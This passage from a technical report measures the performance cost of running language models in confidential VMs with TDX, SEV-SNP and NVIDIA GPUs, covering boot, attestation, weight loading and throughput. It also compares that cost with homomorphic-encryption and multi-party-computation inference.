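Boot time grows with memory largely because the hypervisor separates all of the VM's memory from the host's before launch. It also depends heavily on software versions. On an older Linux kernel that handled memory differently, the SEV-SNP VM booted in 9–10 seconds at every memory size. The bug report *TD guest boot up slowly with huge resource* describes a 64 GB TDX VM that took about 30 seconds longer to boot than expected.

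GPU servers often have far more memory than these VMs. Going from 128 to 256 GB added 5.3 seconds to the boot time under TDX, so a VM with a terabyte might take nearly a minute to boot if the trend continued. Giving a VM direct control of a GPU also adds to the boot time, because the host has to allocate the VM's memory, fix it in place and map it for the device before the VM starts (cpaelzer, 2024, *Slow VFIO guest startup*). This delay grows with memory too, but it affects ordinary VMs as well, so it doesn't necessarily widen the gap between them and confidential VMs.

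A confidential VM also must accept each part of its memory before using it, which stops the host from secretly substituting other memory. Accepting all the memory at boot is a serious performance problem, according to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference. Linux instead accepts memory in 2-megabyte chunks as programs need it, which moves the delay from boot to first use.

Misono and colleagues measured this delay with a program that requested 32 GB at once. Its first run took 29.1 seconds under TDX, compared with 15.2 seconds in a normal VM. Under SEV-SNP it took 28.1 seconds, compared with 17.6 in a normal VM. A second run in the same VM took within 5% of the normal time. At the TDX rate, loading 59 GiB of weights into unused CPU memory would add about 26 seconds, though a multithreaded loader might add less.

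### Preparing the GPU and fetching the software

According to NVIDIA's *Early Access* guide to confidential containers, software in the VM then prepares the GPU early in the boot, and an attestation agent later switches the GPU to its ready state. There appears to be no public timing for either step, except for the 10–20 seconds that Yin and Wang needed to set up a partition on their B300 server.

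Downloading the serving software can take longer than all the earlier startup steps combined. Programs such as vLLM usually come as container images, which package a program with its libraries. In NVIDIA's design, the confidential VM itself downloads the image. NVIDIA warns that downloading a large image may exceed the default two-minute limit and tells administrators to allow more than five minutes. An operator can avoid the download by building the software into the VM's disk image.

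### Attestation and the decryption key

Schambach and colleagues found that attesting a TDX VM with an H200 GPU took 1.16 seconds on average over 100 runs. Most of that time probably went to checking the GPU and communicating with the verifier, since Misono and colleagues found that producing and checking a CPU report takes about 4 milliseconds for TDX and 10 for SEV-SNP. To check the GPU, the verifier validates a chain of certificates, queries NVIDIA to see whether any have been revoked, and obtains reference values for the GPU's driver and firmware.

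Attestation would probably take somewhat longer in a real deployment. Schambach and colleagues ran the verifier on the same machine and stored Intel's certificates there in advance. They also skipped the final check of the CPU report because their server was a pre-production model, and they skipped any GPU measurements that the verifier did not recognize. Even several seconds of attestation would be short compared with the rest of a cold start.

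Some systems repeat attestation while the server is running. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network in which each confidential VM attests again about every 72 minutes. If a server stopped all other work for 1.16 seconds each time, it would lose less than 0.03% of its capacity.

The key that decrypts private weights comes from a key broker, a service that the model's owner trusts. Red Hat (2026) describes one called Trustee, which checks the attestation evidence against a policy and then sends the key to the VM. Schambach and colleagues stopped timing when the VM received the attestation result, so their figure excludes key delivery, which should be quick because a key is only a few dozen bytes.

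### Reading and decrypting the weights

Attestation at boot doesn't cover the weights, because the server reads them from disk later. Tinfoil (2026) solves this with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. Its Modelwrap tool hashes every 4-kilobyte block of the model's files, then combines the hashes until a single root hash remains, which the attestation report covers. Whenever the serving program reads a block, Linux checks it against the root hash and returns an error if the block doesn't match.

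On a fast solid-state drive, these checks made reading the files take about 80% longer. Tinfoil expects Linux 6.19 to improve this by roughly 35%. Reading would then take about 17% longer than without the checks if the improvement is a cut in reading time, or about 33% longer if it is an increase in reading speed. The checks don't affect the model's speed once its weights are on the GPU.

Hashing reveals tampering but doesn't hide the weights. Owners who want to keep them secret can also encrypt the disk and release the key only to an attested VM, but Tinfoil gives no timing for decryption. *Towards Trust Proof for Secure Confidential Virtual Machines* (2024) has the closest measurement, from a prototype on SEV, AMD's older technology. Booting took 46.0 seconds from an encrypted system disk and 29.4 from an unencrypted one. Most of the extra time was spent in the VM's firmware, which plays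 no part in reading weights later, so the result is a poor guide to how long encrypted weights take to load.

Decryption should be fairly quick, judging by the cipher's speed. One CPU core on Asad and Grunseid's server could encrypt 13.9 GB per second. Disk encryption usually uses the same cipher in a different mode. At a similar speed, one core would decrypt 59 GiB in about 4.6 seconds.

### Loading GPT-OSS-120B onto the GPU

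The slowest stage in the published tests was loading the weights onto the GPU, mostly because of inefficient software. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights take up 59 GiB in 15 files, into vLLM on two Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode:

| Loader | B300 (seconds) | RTX Pro 6000 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM's default | 287.1 | 287.4 |
| Default with eight threads | 56.8 | 66.8 |
| fastsafetensors | 36.3 | 36.8 |
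| Pool of eight CUDA contexts | 20.0 | 20.5 |
| Pool created in advance | 8.4 | 8.8 |

At the 11.3 GB/s that one context reached on the B300, copying 59 GiB should take about 5.6 seconds, so the encrypted link explains only about 2% of the 287 seconds. The fixed overhead of small copies is also an unlikely cause, because even at 330 microseconds each, it would take about 850,000 copies to fill the remaining time. Yin and Wang attribute the delay to software that parses and prepares the files one after another and then sends everything through one context. The nearly identical times on two very different GPUs support this explanation.

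Eight threads made loading on the B300 five times as fast. The extra threads probably helped by reading and preparing files in parallel, since more threads don't speed up encrypted transfers within one context. The fastsafetensors library reduced the time further by copying large blocks of a file to the GPU and splitting them into individual weight matrices there.

The context pool speeds up the transfer. Eight workers, each with its own CUDA context, send different parts of the model at the same time, and fast copies within the GPU then move the weights into the memory vLLM uses. But creating and destroying contexts is slow in confidential mode. For eight workers, Yin and Wang measured 5.2 seconds to create the contexts, 3.9 to destroy them and 0.3 to allocate pinned memory, or 9.4 seconds in total.

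Loading took 254 seconds when the loader created new contexts for each file, and 20 seconds when it kept the same eight contexts for the whole load. Yin and Wang attribute the slower time to the 9.4 seconds of context setup and removal. Even if the loader spent 9.4 seconds on each of the 15 files, that would account for only 141 seconds, so something else must have slowed it too.

The fastest version creates the pool before loading begins and destroys it in the background afterward. This saved another 11.6 seconds, close to the 9.4 seconds that setup and removal took. A new server still has to create the contexts, but it can do so during other startup work.

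The "34x model-load slowdown" in Yin and Wang's abstract compares slow software with fast software. Every time in the table comes from confidential mode, so the figure does not measure the overhead of confidential computing. The default loader might also take minutes in normal mode, but Yin and Wang did not test that. Single-context bandwidth gives a partial estimate of the overhead. The copy alone would take about 1.1 seconds in normal mode, 4.5 seconds less than in confidential mode.

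Even the fastest loader averaged only 7.6 GB/s over the whole load, less than one context can transfer and far below the 34.2 GB/s that several processes reached together. Most of the 8.4 seconds therefore probably went to work other than the encrypted copy. Yin and Wang label this result "warm", which may mean that the files were already in CPU memory. A first load from disk could take longer.

### Swapping three models on one H100

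An operator with many rarely used models may have to load weights all day, not just at startup. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues studied this on a VM with one H100, which served Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Granite-7B but held only one at a time. Each model had 16 to 27 gigabytes of weights. Requests for each model waited in a queue until the server loaded that model and processed a batch. The researchers ran 20-minute tests of four scheduling strategies with three traffic patterns: requests at irregular intervals, bursts separated by idle periods, and a gradual rise to a peak followed by a decline.

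Throughput was 45–70% higher in normal mode. Confidential mode also caused the server to miss more deadlines:

| Time limit | Requests finished in time, normal | Requests finished in time, confidential |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 70% | 50% |
| 60 seconds | 85% | 70% |
| 80 seconds | Over 90% | Over 90% |

Loading caused most of this gap. Once a model was on the GPU, it processed requests at the same rate in both modes, and unloading it took at most 0.01 seconds. Even in normal mode, the GPU spent less than half its time on inference and most of the rest on loading.

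The study's figures for GPU use suggest that each load took roughly 1.5 to 2 times as long in confidential mode. The GPU spent about 50% more of its time on inference in normal mode, and the estimate assumes that all the remaining time went to loading and that the server did the same amount of work between swaps in both modes. The slowdown is much smaller than for raw transfers, probably because loading also includes disk reads and other work on the CPU.

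These results apply to operators with more models than their GPUs can hold. The three models in the test have about 60 GB of weights in total, so all three could have stayed loaded on the 80 GB H100 without swapping, with some room left for KV caches.

When swapping is unavoidable, larger batches spread each model load over more requests. The three strategies that aimed for the most efficient batch size had much higher throughput than the one that chose smaller batches to meet deadlines. But that one met more deadlines, because requests waited less for a batch to fill. Confidential mode makes this tradeoff harder because models load more slowly.

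### Adding servers, switching models and recovering from failures

Operators who add servers as traffic rises need them to start before users notice a delay. Yin and Wang argue that confidential GPUs can't be used this way if loading takes 287 seconds, but can if it takes 8.4. Their argument holds for a VM that is already running. A new VM also has to boot, pass attestation and finish starting vLLM, so it would probably need closer to a minute even with the fast loader, or several minutes if it has to download a large container image.

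Keeping spare VMs booted and attested avoids most of this delay. *Confidential Serverless Computing* (2025) presents a system for short CPU jobs that, once running, starts a new job in 2.4 seconds, compared with about 8.3 seconds to boot a confidential VM. However, spare confidential VMs take up more memory than ordinary ones. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Niroula, Shan and Ding, 2026) explains that a host can normally store one copy of data that several VMs share, such as software libraries or model weights, but can't do this for confidential VMs because each one encrypts its memory with a different key. Fewer spare VMs therefore fit on a server, which makes cold starts more common.

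A spare AI VM that must be ready immediately also ties up a GPU. Borrowing an idle GPU from ordinary work is difficult because, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, every GPU on a server must be in confidential mode if any one is. Operators therefore have to set aside whole servers for confidential work.

Switching models is faster than starting a new server because the VM and GPU are already running and attested. If the new model's weights are in CPU memory, the server also doesn't need to read them from disk. Keeping idle models in GPU memory would avoid the encrypted transfer from CPU to GPU memory as well. *Tangram* (2025) does this on ordinary servers by giving the KV cache only the memory it needs and using the rest for idle models' weights.

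Recovery time depends on what failed. If only the serving program crashes, the VM can restart it and reload the weights. If the whole VM fails, its replacement has to repeat the entire sequence. Tinfoil's VMs, for example, keep nothing between boots unless a customer adds encrypted storage.

When a server fails, the others need enough spare capacity to handle its load until a replacement has loaded the weights. Suppose four servers can each handle 10 requests per second and 32 arrive each second. If one fails, the other three fall behind by two requests per second. A reload that takes 287 seconds would leave a backlog of about 570 requests, while one that takes 8.4 seconds would leave about 17. If the key broker is unavailable, the replacement can boot but can't decrypt private weights.

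## Claims of near-zero overhead on Blackwell

NVIDIA's page on the Blackwell architecture states that confidential computing delivers "nearly identical throughput performance compared to unencrypted modes". Some Blackwell servers come close to this. In other published tests, confidential mode cut a Blackwell server's throughput by about half.

The claim covers only throughput, not time to first token or model loading time. NVIDIA doesn't specify which model, software or load it applies to. On the same page, NVIDIA describes Blackwell as working with "TEE-I/O capable hosts", which exchange data with the GPU without bounce buffers, so the claim may refer to a setup that customers could not yet use. Verma and Drean found a similar statement in NVIDIA's technical brief, also without measurements.

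Other near-zero figures refer only to the GPU's arithmetic. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* opens by reporting that matrix multiplication runs at 99.8% of normal speed. That figure is accurate, but in the paper Phala summarizes, busy servers with the same kind of GPU lost 13–28% of their throughput.

### NVIDIA's B300 benchmark

In 2026, NVIDIA published measurements under the headline figure of 98% of normal performance. It served Qwen3.5-397B, stored in eight-bit format, on B300 GPUs in a TDX VM. Every answer had 1,024 tokens. The table shows the throughput lost in confidential mode:

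| Requests at once | Loss, 1,024-token prompts | Loss, 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Only two of the 14 results reach 98% of normal throughput. The average loss is 3.9%, so "about 96%" would be a better summary. NVIDIA's text includes the phrase "up to 98%", but the subtitle omits "up to".

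NVIDIA also lists changes of −0.9% to −8.1% in the time per output token, probably meaning that performance got worse by those percentages. Read literally, the minus signs would mean that tokens arrived faster in confidential mode, which can't be right because throughput fell by similar amounts.

The server ran SGLang 0.5.12 with one patch for SGLang and another for FlashInfer, a library of GPU functions for language models. The patches add the worker thread for blocked copies and replace the unreliable event timers. NVIDIA also tells readers to use particular settings for CPU power and for assigning virtual CPUs to physical cores. The results therefore show what a tuned server can achieve, and a customer who installs the standard release may see much larger losses.

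Several details that would help in judging the results are missing:

- NVIDIA collected the time to first token, and the text above the table says it is included, but the table has no such column.
- NVIDIA doesn't state how many GPUs served the model or how it divided the model among them. The weights take up about 397 gigabytes, so they need at least two B300s.
- The table gives percentages without the underlying throughput, and NVIDIA doesn't say whether it repeated the runs. Differences of two or three points between rows may be noise.
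- The lightest load was four requests, so the test leaves out a single user, the case in which other researchers found the largest slowdowns.

Leaving out time to first token matters because this delay can rise with little effect on throughput. If the first token takes 5% of a request's total time, a 20% increase in that delay makes the whole request 1% longer. Asad and Grunseid found such a difference with Nemotron-3-Super on a B200. Throughput fell by 1.7–2.8% with the standard graph setting, while the average time to first token rose by 2–10% across their tests. With Qwen3-8B and no patches, it rose by 58%, from 259 to 409 milliseconds.

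### The option missing from the baseline

NVIDIA notes that its baseline ran without `--enable-symm-mem`, an SGLang option that turns on symmetric memory. With this feature, each GPU keeps the data it shares at the same virtual address, which allows faster versions of operations such as all-reduce. According to NVIDIA's announcement, the feature can make small and medium messages up to 2.5 times as fast on servers with eight GPUs.

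The symmetric memory option could have sped up the unprotected server, because the all-reduces in decode are small. If that server spent 10% of its time on all-reduces and the option made them 2.5 times as fast, each step would take 6% less time. If the confidential server couldn't use the option, a measured loss of 5% would then become about 11% against the faster baseline.

The real effect may be much smaller. SGLang has its own fast all-reduce function for small messages, and a server that splits only the experts across GPUs makes fewer all-reduces. NVIDIA doesn't explain why it left symmetric memory off. It may have wanted to run the same software in both modes, since some fast all-reduce methods use multicast, which confidential mode blocks. Using the same software makes the effect of encryption easier to measure, but the result leaves out the speed a buyer loses if they give up symmetric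 memory to use confidential mode. Nobody has published the benchmark with symmetric memory on.

### Phala's results with unmodified vLLM

Yin and Wang, who work for Phala, measured much larger losses on one B300 with vLLM. The last column below, calculated from their throughput figures, shows how much longer the server took on average to produce each token, counting all users' tokens together.

| Model | Normal (tokens/s) | Confidential (tokens/s) | Loss | Added server time per token (microseconds) |
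|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 3,302 | 2,873 | 13.0% | 45 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2,357 | 2,022 | 14.2% | 70 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5,282 | 3,981 | 24.6% | 62 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 5,583 | 4,040 | 27.6% | 68 |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, whose percentage loss was about twice that of the dense models. Confidential mode added almost the same time per token to both Gemma models. The mixture-of-experts version lost a larger share mainly because it was faster to begin with, taking 179 microseconds per token in normal mode, compared with 424 for the dense version. Yin and Wang instead attribute the larger loss to choosing experts, which requires more small exchanges between the CPU and GPU at each step.

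Extra exchanges may still explain part of the loss. When Yin and Wang turned off vLLM's overlapping of steps in both modes, confidential mode still slowed Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by about 5%, compared with about 1% for Qwen3.6-27B. Shorter steps alone would not produce a gap that large. Differences in load could also affect the comparison, because they state the number of simultaneous requests only for Gemma-4-31B.

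These losses come from servers that were generating text as fast as they could, unlike the rate-capped test of GPT-OSS-120B, which lost only 1.1%.

### Tinfoil's comparison of serving programs

Verma and Drean, of Tinfoil, provide the most direct evidence that the overhead depends on the serving software. They ran Gemma 4 31B on one B300 with vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and SGLang, and also compared serving programs running Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s. NVIDIA had adapted TensorRT-LLM and SGLang for confidential mode, but not vLLM. Confidential mode increased the time per output token by as little as 1% with an adapted program. With vLLM, the increase was about 30% on busy servers and more than 100% when there were few requests.

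They then varied the load on Kimi K2.6, using vLLM and splitting the model across all eight GPUs:

| Requests at once | Prompts | Increase in time per output token | Loss of decode throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | 118% | 48% |
| 4 | Short | 99% | 48% |
| 16 | Long | 69% | 37% |
| 32 | Long | 49% | 30% |

An operator serving one request at a time would need nearly twice as many GPUs to produce the same output. The loss falls as the load rises, but the prompts also get longer between the second and third rows, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of load. Adding more requests may not reduce the loss much further, because the same model lost 32% with 128 requests in a separate comparison. Verma and Drean suggest assuming a loss of 25–30% when planning capacity for busy Blackwell servers with unadapted software.

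The test of prompt length used Gemma 4 31B on one B300, with the number of requests fixed at eight. The last two columns are calculated from the reported throughput and show each request's total time divided by its number of output tokens.

| Input / output tokens | Normal (tokens/s) | Confidential (tokens/s) | Loss | Normal time per token (ms) | Added time per token (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
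| 128 / 128 | 569.3 | 444.1 | 22.0% | 14.1 | 4.0 |
| 8,192 / 512 | 272.4 | 242.4 | 11.0% | 29.4 | 3.6 |

The percentage loss halved, but confidential mode added nearly the same time per token in both tests, so users with long prompts still wait for that delay at every token. The results support Verma and Drean's explanation that the delay is fixed and makes up a smaller share of the total time when longer requests give the GPU more work.

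The loss can be large even with long prompts. Yin and Wang report that DeepSeek V4 Flash was 1.56–1.69 times slower on a B300 with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. If those factors refer to throughput, it fell by 36–41%.

### Software and load

The published Blackwell results fall into two groups according to whether the serving software had fixes for confidential mode:

| Test | Software | Load | Throughput loss |
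|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, Qwen3.5-397B | Patched SGLang | 4–256 requests | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang, four models on one B300 | Unmodified vLLM | Busy server | 13–28% |
| Verma and Drean, Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s | Unmodified vLLM | 32 requests | 30% |
| Verma and Drean, Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s | Unmodified vLLM | 1 request | 48% |

Software seems to matter more than load. Going from one request to 32 reduced Kimi's loss by 18 percentage points, but the remaining loss was still four times the worst result in NVIDIA's benchmark. On the patched server, the loss varied by only 6.5 points across loads, because the patches had removed most of the fixed delay.

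The tests used different models, so they can't show exactly how many percentage points each factor contributes. Rerunning NVIDIA's benchmark with the standard release of SGLang would show this for one model, but nobody has published that result. Asad and Grunseid's independent measurements support the patched results, with losses of about 1.5–3% for long answers on four and eight B200s.

NVIDIA's claim is therefore reasonable for a well-configured server that runs patched software and generates fairly long answers, but wrong for many servers running unmodified vLLM. The benchmark also doesn't cover training, where confidential mode reduced throughput by 10–30% in the published tests on eight Blackwell GPUs.

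### Has the overhead fallen with each generation?

Published measurements do not show the overhead shrinking as GPUs improve. Yin and Wang make the closest comparison between Hopper and Blackwell, running the same model with similar requests on an H200 and a B300. Both losses in the table are relative to the fastest unprotected setting on the same GPU.

| GPU | Normal (tokens/s) | Confidential, default (tokens/s) | Loss | Confidential, overlap off (tokens/s) | Loss |
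|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 3,497 | 3,106 | 11.2% | 3,133 | 10.4% |
| B300 | 4,522 | 3,550 | 21.5% | 4,104 | 9.2% |

With vLLM's default settings, the newer GPU lost almost twice as large a share of its throughput. One reason is that a fixed delay takes up a larger share of a shorter step. If confidential mode adds 2 milliseconds to a 20-millisecond step, the server loses 9% of its throughput. If a new GPU cuts the step to 10 milliseconds and the delay stays at 2, the loss is 17%. The customer still benefits from the upgrade, because a confidential step takes 12 milliseconds instead of 22.

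The B300's higher speed only partly explains why its loss was larger than the H200's in Yin and Wang's test. Confidential mode added 36 microseconds of server time per token on the H200. The same delay on the B300 would have produced a loss of 14%, but the measured delay was 61 microseconds. The rest probably came from overlapping transfers slowing each other down on the B300, since turning overlap off brought its loss below the H200's.

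That last result is less certain than it looks. When Yin and Wang repeated the B300 test on new VMs, the loss with overlap off was 17%. The two GPUs were also in different servers and ran different versions of vLLM.

The RTX Pro 6000 and B300 mentioned earlier, which lost about 10% and 26% respectively, are both Blackwell GPUs, so comparing their losses does not compare GPU generations. Yin and Wang call the software "the same stack", but they used a newer version of vLLM on the B300 because the older one would not run on it.

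A fixed delay could explain the whole difference in loss between those two GPUs. For the same delay to cause a 10% loss on the RTX Pro 6000 and a 26% loss on the B300, the B300 would have to be about 3.2 times as fast in normal mode and 2.6 times as fast in confidential mode. In Yin and Wang's matched tests, the B300's confidential throughput was 1.55–3.80 times that of the RTX Pro 6000, so a factor of 2.6 is plausible.

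Verma and Drean also found higher overhead on Blackwell. They suggest planning for 25–30% on busy servers, compared with about 14% on Hopper. They attribute the difference mainly to slower kernel launches and the loss of multicast. They expect that NVIDIA can fix the slow launches but consider the loss of multicast more permanent.

Even within the Hopper generation, Zhu and colleagues measured a larger loss on the H200 than on the H100, although the two GPUs were in different servers. Hopper's overhead can also be high; Schambach and colleagues found losses of about 26–39% on an H200.

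The recent improvement has come mostly from software. NVIDIA's patched B300 server lost less performance than most Hopper servers in earlier studies, but those servers lacked the fixes. The fixes also help Hopper. Yin and Wang's worker thread raised the H200's throughput in confidential mode by 6–7%, which would cut the loss in the table from 11% to about 5–6%. Nobody appears to have tested fully patched software on both generations with the same model.

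### What TEE-IO would remove

TEE-IO could reduce the overhead in hardware, without changes to each serving program. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the two standards it combines. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a confidential VM establish trust in a device and admit it to the protected area. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts traffic in the hardware at each end of the PCIe link.

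Once the VM trusts the GPU, the GPU can read and write the VM's private memory directly. The CPU no longer has to encrypt the data in software or copy it into a bounce buffer. This should speed up large transfers, such as restoring a KV cache, and let small copies run in the background again.

TEE-IO would leave some of the overhead in place, because it doesn't change the encryption of CPU memory or NVLink and wouldn't restore multicast. Its effect on kernel launches is uncertain, because Verma and Drean found that most of the extra launch time came from setup before encryption. They still expect TEE-IO to close much of the gap on servers with unadapted software. A server like the one in NVIDIA's benchmark has less to gain in ordinary text generation, since it already loses only 1.0–7.5%.

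### Which parts of TEE-IO work

TEE-IO needs support from the CPU, the GPU, the firmware, the operating systems and NVIDIA's driver. If a PCIe switch sits between the CPU and GPU, it has to pass the encrypted traffic through as well. Some of these parts exist, but published tests have yet to show them working together:

| Part | Available or announced | Working with an NVIDIA GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Intel CPU | Xeon 6 supports TDX Connect, Intel's version of TEE-IO | No published test |
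| AMD CPU | AMD has described its own version, SEV-TIO | No published test |
| GPU | NVIDIA calls Blackwell "TEE-I/O capable" | Published tests use bounce buffers |
| Linux | First support for PCIe link encryption in version 6.19 | Not sufficient without the other parts |
| NVIDIA driver | NVIDIA has announced support | Versions 580, 590 and 595 used bounce buffers in the documented setups |

NVIDIA's documents are inconsistent about whether Blackwell systems can already avoid bounce buffers. In one section of a 2025 paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur write that TDISP and IDE can replace bounce buffers with a compatible CPU, a Blackwell GPU and "supported firmware and driver releases". Later in the paper, they describe this as something that systems can use "in the future". NVIDIA's release notes for driver version 580, from the same month as the paper, list the B200 and RTX PRO 6000 only with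 a bounce buffer.

Intel wrote in 2025 that NVIDIA "plans to support" TEE-IO on Blackwell and that support in host operating systems would probably come later that year. Schambach and colleagues, citing NVIDIA's notes for version 590, report that NVIDIA did not yet support Intel's or AMD's technology.

A recent Linux version is not enough to avoid bounce buffers. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid used a Xeon 6 processor and B200 GPUs, both models that should support TEE-IO, with NVIDIA driver 595.71.05 and Linux 7.0.9, which is newer than 6.19. Their transfers still went through bounce buffers, and they describe the necessary hardware and driver support as not yet shipping on their system.

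NVIDIA's supported software for confidential containers was also built for an older kernel. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for a 2026 version list Intel and AMD hosts running Ubuntu 25.10 with Linux 6.17 or later. This listing covers confidential mode in general and doesn't imply support for TEE-IO.

It is unclear whether NVIDIA has enabled TEE-IO in a driver released since the summer of 2026. Buyers can check for it in NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, which lists the confidential modes that each combination of GPU, firmware and driver supports, and then confirm that the cloud provider has turned it on. There appears to be no published benchmark of TEE-IO on an NVIDIA GPU, so claims about its speed are still predictions.

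### Vera Rubin

NVIDIA promises "near-unencrypted performance" for the Vera Rubin NVL72 but does not appear to have published any throughput figures to support this. Blackwell's results can't substitute for them, because a better connection between the CPU and GPU could shorten the delay that confidential computing adds, while a faster GPU would make any remaining delay a larger share of each step.

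## Hardware protection compared with cryptographic inference

Confidential mode keeps a prompt secret only if the chips resist attack. Cryptographic inference does not have this requirement, because the server never holds the prompt in plaintext, but it is far slower. On one H100, a November 2026 system takes 94.5 seconds to process an encrypted 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B, compared with less than a tenth of a second for an H100 in confidential mode.

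### Computing on encrypted or divided data

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a server run a model on an encrypted prompt without decrypting it. The user encrypts the prompt, keeps the key and decrypts the result. Most systems for language models use CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic that packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and can add them, multiply them or rotate them into different positions. After a limited number of multiplications in a row, the server has to refresh the ciphertext with a slow procedure called bootstrapping. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured a bootstrapping time of 18.8 milliseconds on an H100.

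Secure multi-party computation (MPC) instead splits each number into random-looking shares and gives them to different parties. Anyone who obtains all the shares can add them up to recover the number, so the method fails if the parties collude. Each party can add numbers by adding its own shares, but multiplication requires communication. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *FESC*, describe the usual method, in which the parties already hold shares of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of their product *c*. To multiply *x* by *y*, they reveal only *x* − *a* and *y* − *b*, which look random, and then compute shares of:

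*xy* = *c* + (*x* − *a*)*b* + (*y* − *b*)*a* + (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*)

With *x* = 7, *y* = 5, *a* = 3 and *b* = 4, this gives 12 + 16 + 3 + 4 = 35.

The parties in MPC can be the user and the model's provider, in which case the user's computer has to take part throughout the computation. They can also be several servers whose operators promise not to collude. Hybrid protocols use homomorphic encryption for the large matrix products and MPC for the other steps.

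### One transformer layer under encryption

Multiplying encrypted data by known weights is cryptographically simple. Under FHE, it has a multiplicative depth of one, meaning that no multiplication depends on the result of another, however large the matrix. Under MPC, it takes one round of messages. Softmax, which turns attention scores into fractions that add up to 1, is harder because it needs exponentials and division. The FHE scheme CKKS supports neither operation, so the server has to approximate them with polynomials.

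In a paper on their open-source FHE version of Llama 3, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) first shrink the scores, because a narrower range allows a simpler polynomial. They then undo the shrinking in rounds. In each round, they square the results and divide them by the sum of the squares, which has the same effect as doubling the scores. For example, 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, and dividing by their sum, 0.52, gives 0.69 and 0.31. Each round needs another approximate division and another bootstrapping.

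They also timed one layer of Llama-3-8B on an H100, using a data layout from an earlier system called THOR:

| Step | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Multiplying encrypted data by known weights | 38.02 |
| Multiplying two encrypted matrices in attention | 6.78 |
| Softmax | 4.82 |
| Activation function | 0.40 |
| Normalization | 0.10 |
| Bootstrapping, layout changes and other work | 9.12 |

The supposedly easy matrix products took 76% of the time, and most of that time went to preparation. In a separate profile, converting the weights to the format CKKS needs took 28.0 of the 44.1 seconds spent on matrix products, while the multiplications themselves took 3.8. Fan and colleagues' system, Themis, reuses the converted weights and reduced the time for the whole model from 1,652 to 366 seconds. As preparation takes less time, the long chains of dependent steps matter more. In You and colleagues'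 tests on several GPUs, the slowest path consisted mainly of large products in attention and successive bootstrappings in softmax and normalization.

The approximations can also fail on unusual input. Each polynomial is accurate only within a range that Fan and colleagues chose from sample text and widened by 20%. They acknowledge that a prompt could still fall outside the range.

Under MPC, the difficulty is communication, because softmax and activation functions need several rounds of messages and each round has to wait for the network. If a layer needed 100 rounds, a 32-layer model would spend 1.6 seconds waiting on a local network with a half-millisecond round trip, and 160 seconds on an internet connection with a 50-millisecond round trip.

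### Published speeds

The title of the 2023 paper on PUMA, a three-party system, describes LLaMA-7B inference "in five minutes." *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) puts PUMA's time for each additional token, excluding prompt processing, at 164 seconds. The servers exchanged 2.1 gigabytes per token over a 20-gigabit network. BumbleBee, a later hybrid protocol, needs only two parties but took 832 seconds (about 14 minutes) per token on CPUs and exchanged 5.6 gigabytes. Sending that much data over a 100-megabit connection would alone take 7.5 minutes.

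GPUs have since made both approaches much faster. SIGMA uses two servers and a dealer that prepares random data for them in advance. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a compiler that spreads homomorphic inference over several GPUs, and You and colleagues automated the choice of how to divide the work. The table also includes times for two homomorphic systems, NEXUS and Sylph, as reported by Das and colleagues and by You and colleagues.

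| System | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| THOR | BERT-Base, one text | One A100 | 602 s |
| TurboFHE, using THOR's method | BERT-Base, one text | One A100 | 24.6 s |
| TurboFHE, using THOR's method | BERT-Base, one text | Eight H100s | 4.9 s |
| Themis | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | One H100 | 366 s |
| Cerium | Llama-3-8B, prompt | Several GPUs | 43 s |
| Sylph | Llama-3-8B, prompt | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 20 s |
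| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | One H100 | 94.5 s |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | Eight H100s | 25.3 s |
| NEXUS | One token, in batches of 32 | Four A100s | 52 s per request |
| SIGMA | One pass, 7–13 billion parameters | Two GPU servers and a dealer | 23–38 s |

SIGMA's time excludes preparation, in which the dealer must supply 255–419 gigabytes of single-use keys per query. At 9.4 gigabits per second, delivering even the smaller amount takes 217 seconds, although the keys can be delivered before the user sends a prompt. NEXUS's 52 seconds depends on sharing the work among 32 requests. Das and colleagues estimate that a single request would take about 28 minutes.

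Most of the homomorphic results cover only the prompt. *Cachemir* (2026) extends the approach to generating text by keeping an encrypted KV cache.

Homomorphic inference also handles long prompts poorly, because attention compares every token with every other. According to *FESC*, THOR and two other homomorphic systems, EncryptedLLM and MOAI, ran on at most 128 tokens. FESC replaces attention with Mamba's running state, so the work grows only in proportion to the length. A small 12-layer model still took 77.3 minutes to process 2,048 tokens on one A100.

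Das and colleagues found no demonstration of conventional cryptographic inference on a dense model with more than 13 billion parameters. Extrapolating to a model five times as large as any measured, they project that one token from a 70-billion-parameter model would take about two minutes with SIGMA and 2.3 hours with BumbleBee. Confidential GPUs, by contrast, already serve Qwen3.5-397B.

### Why the results are hard to rank

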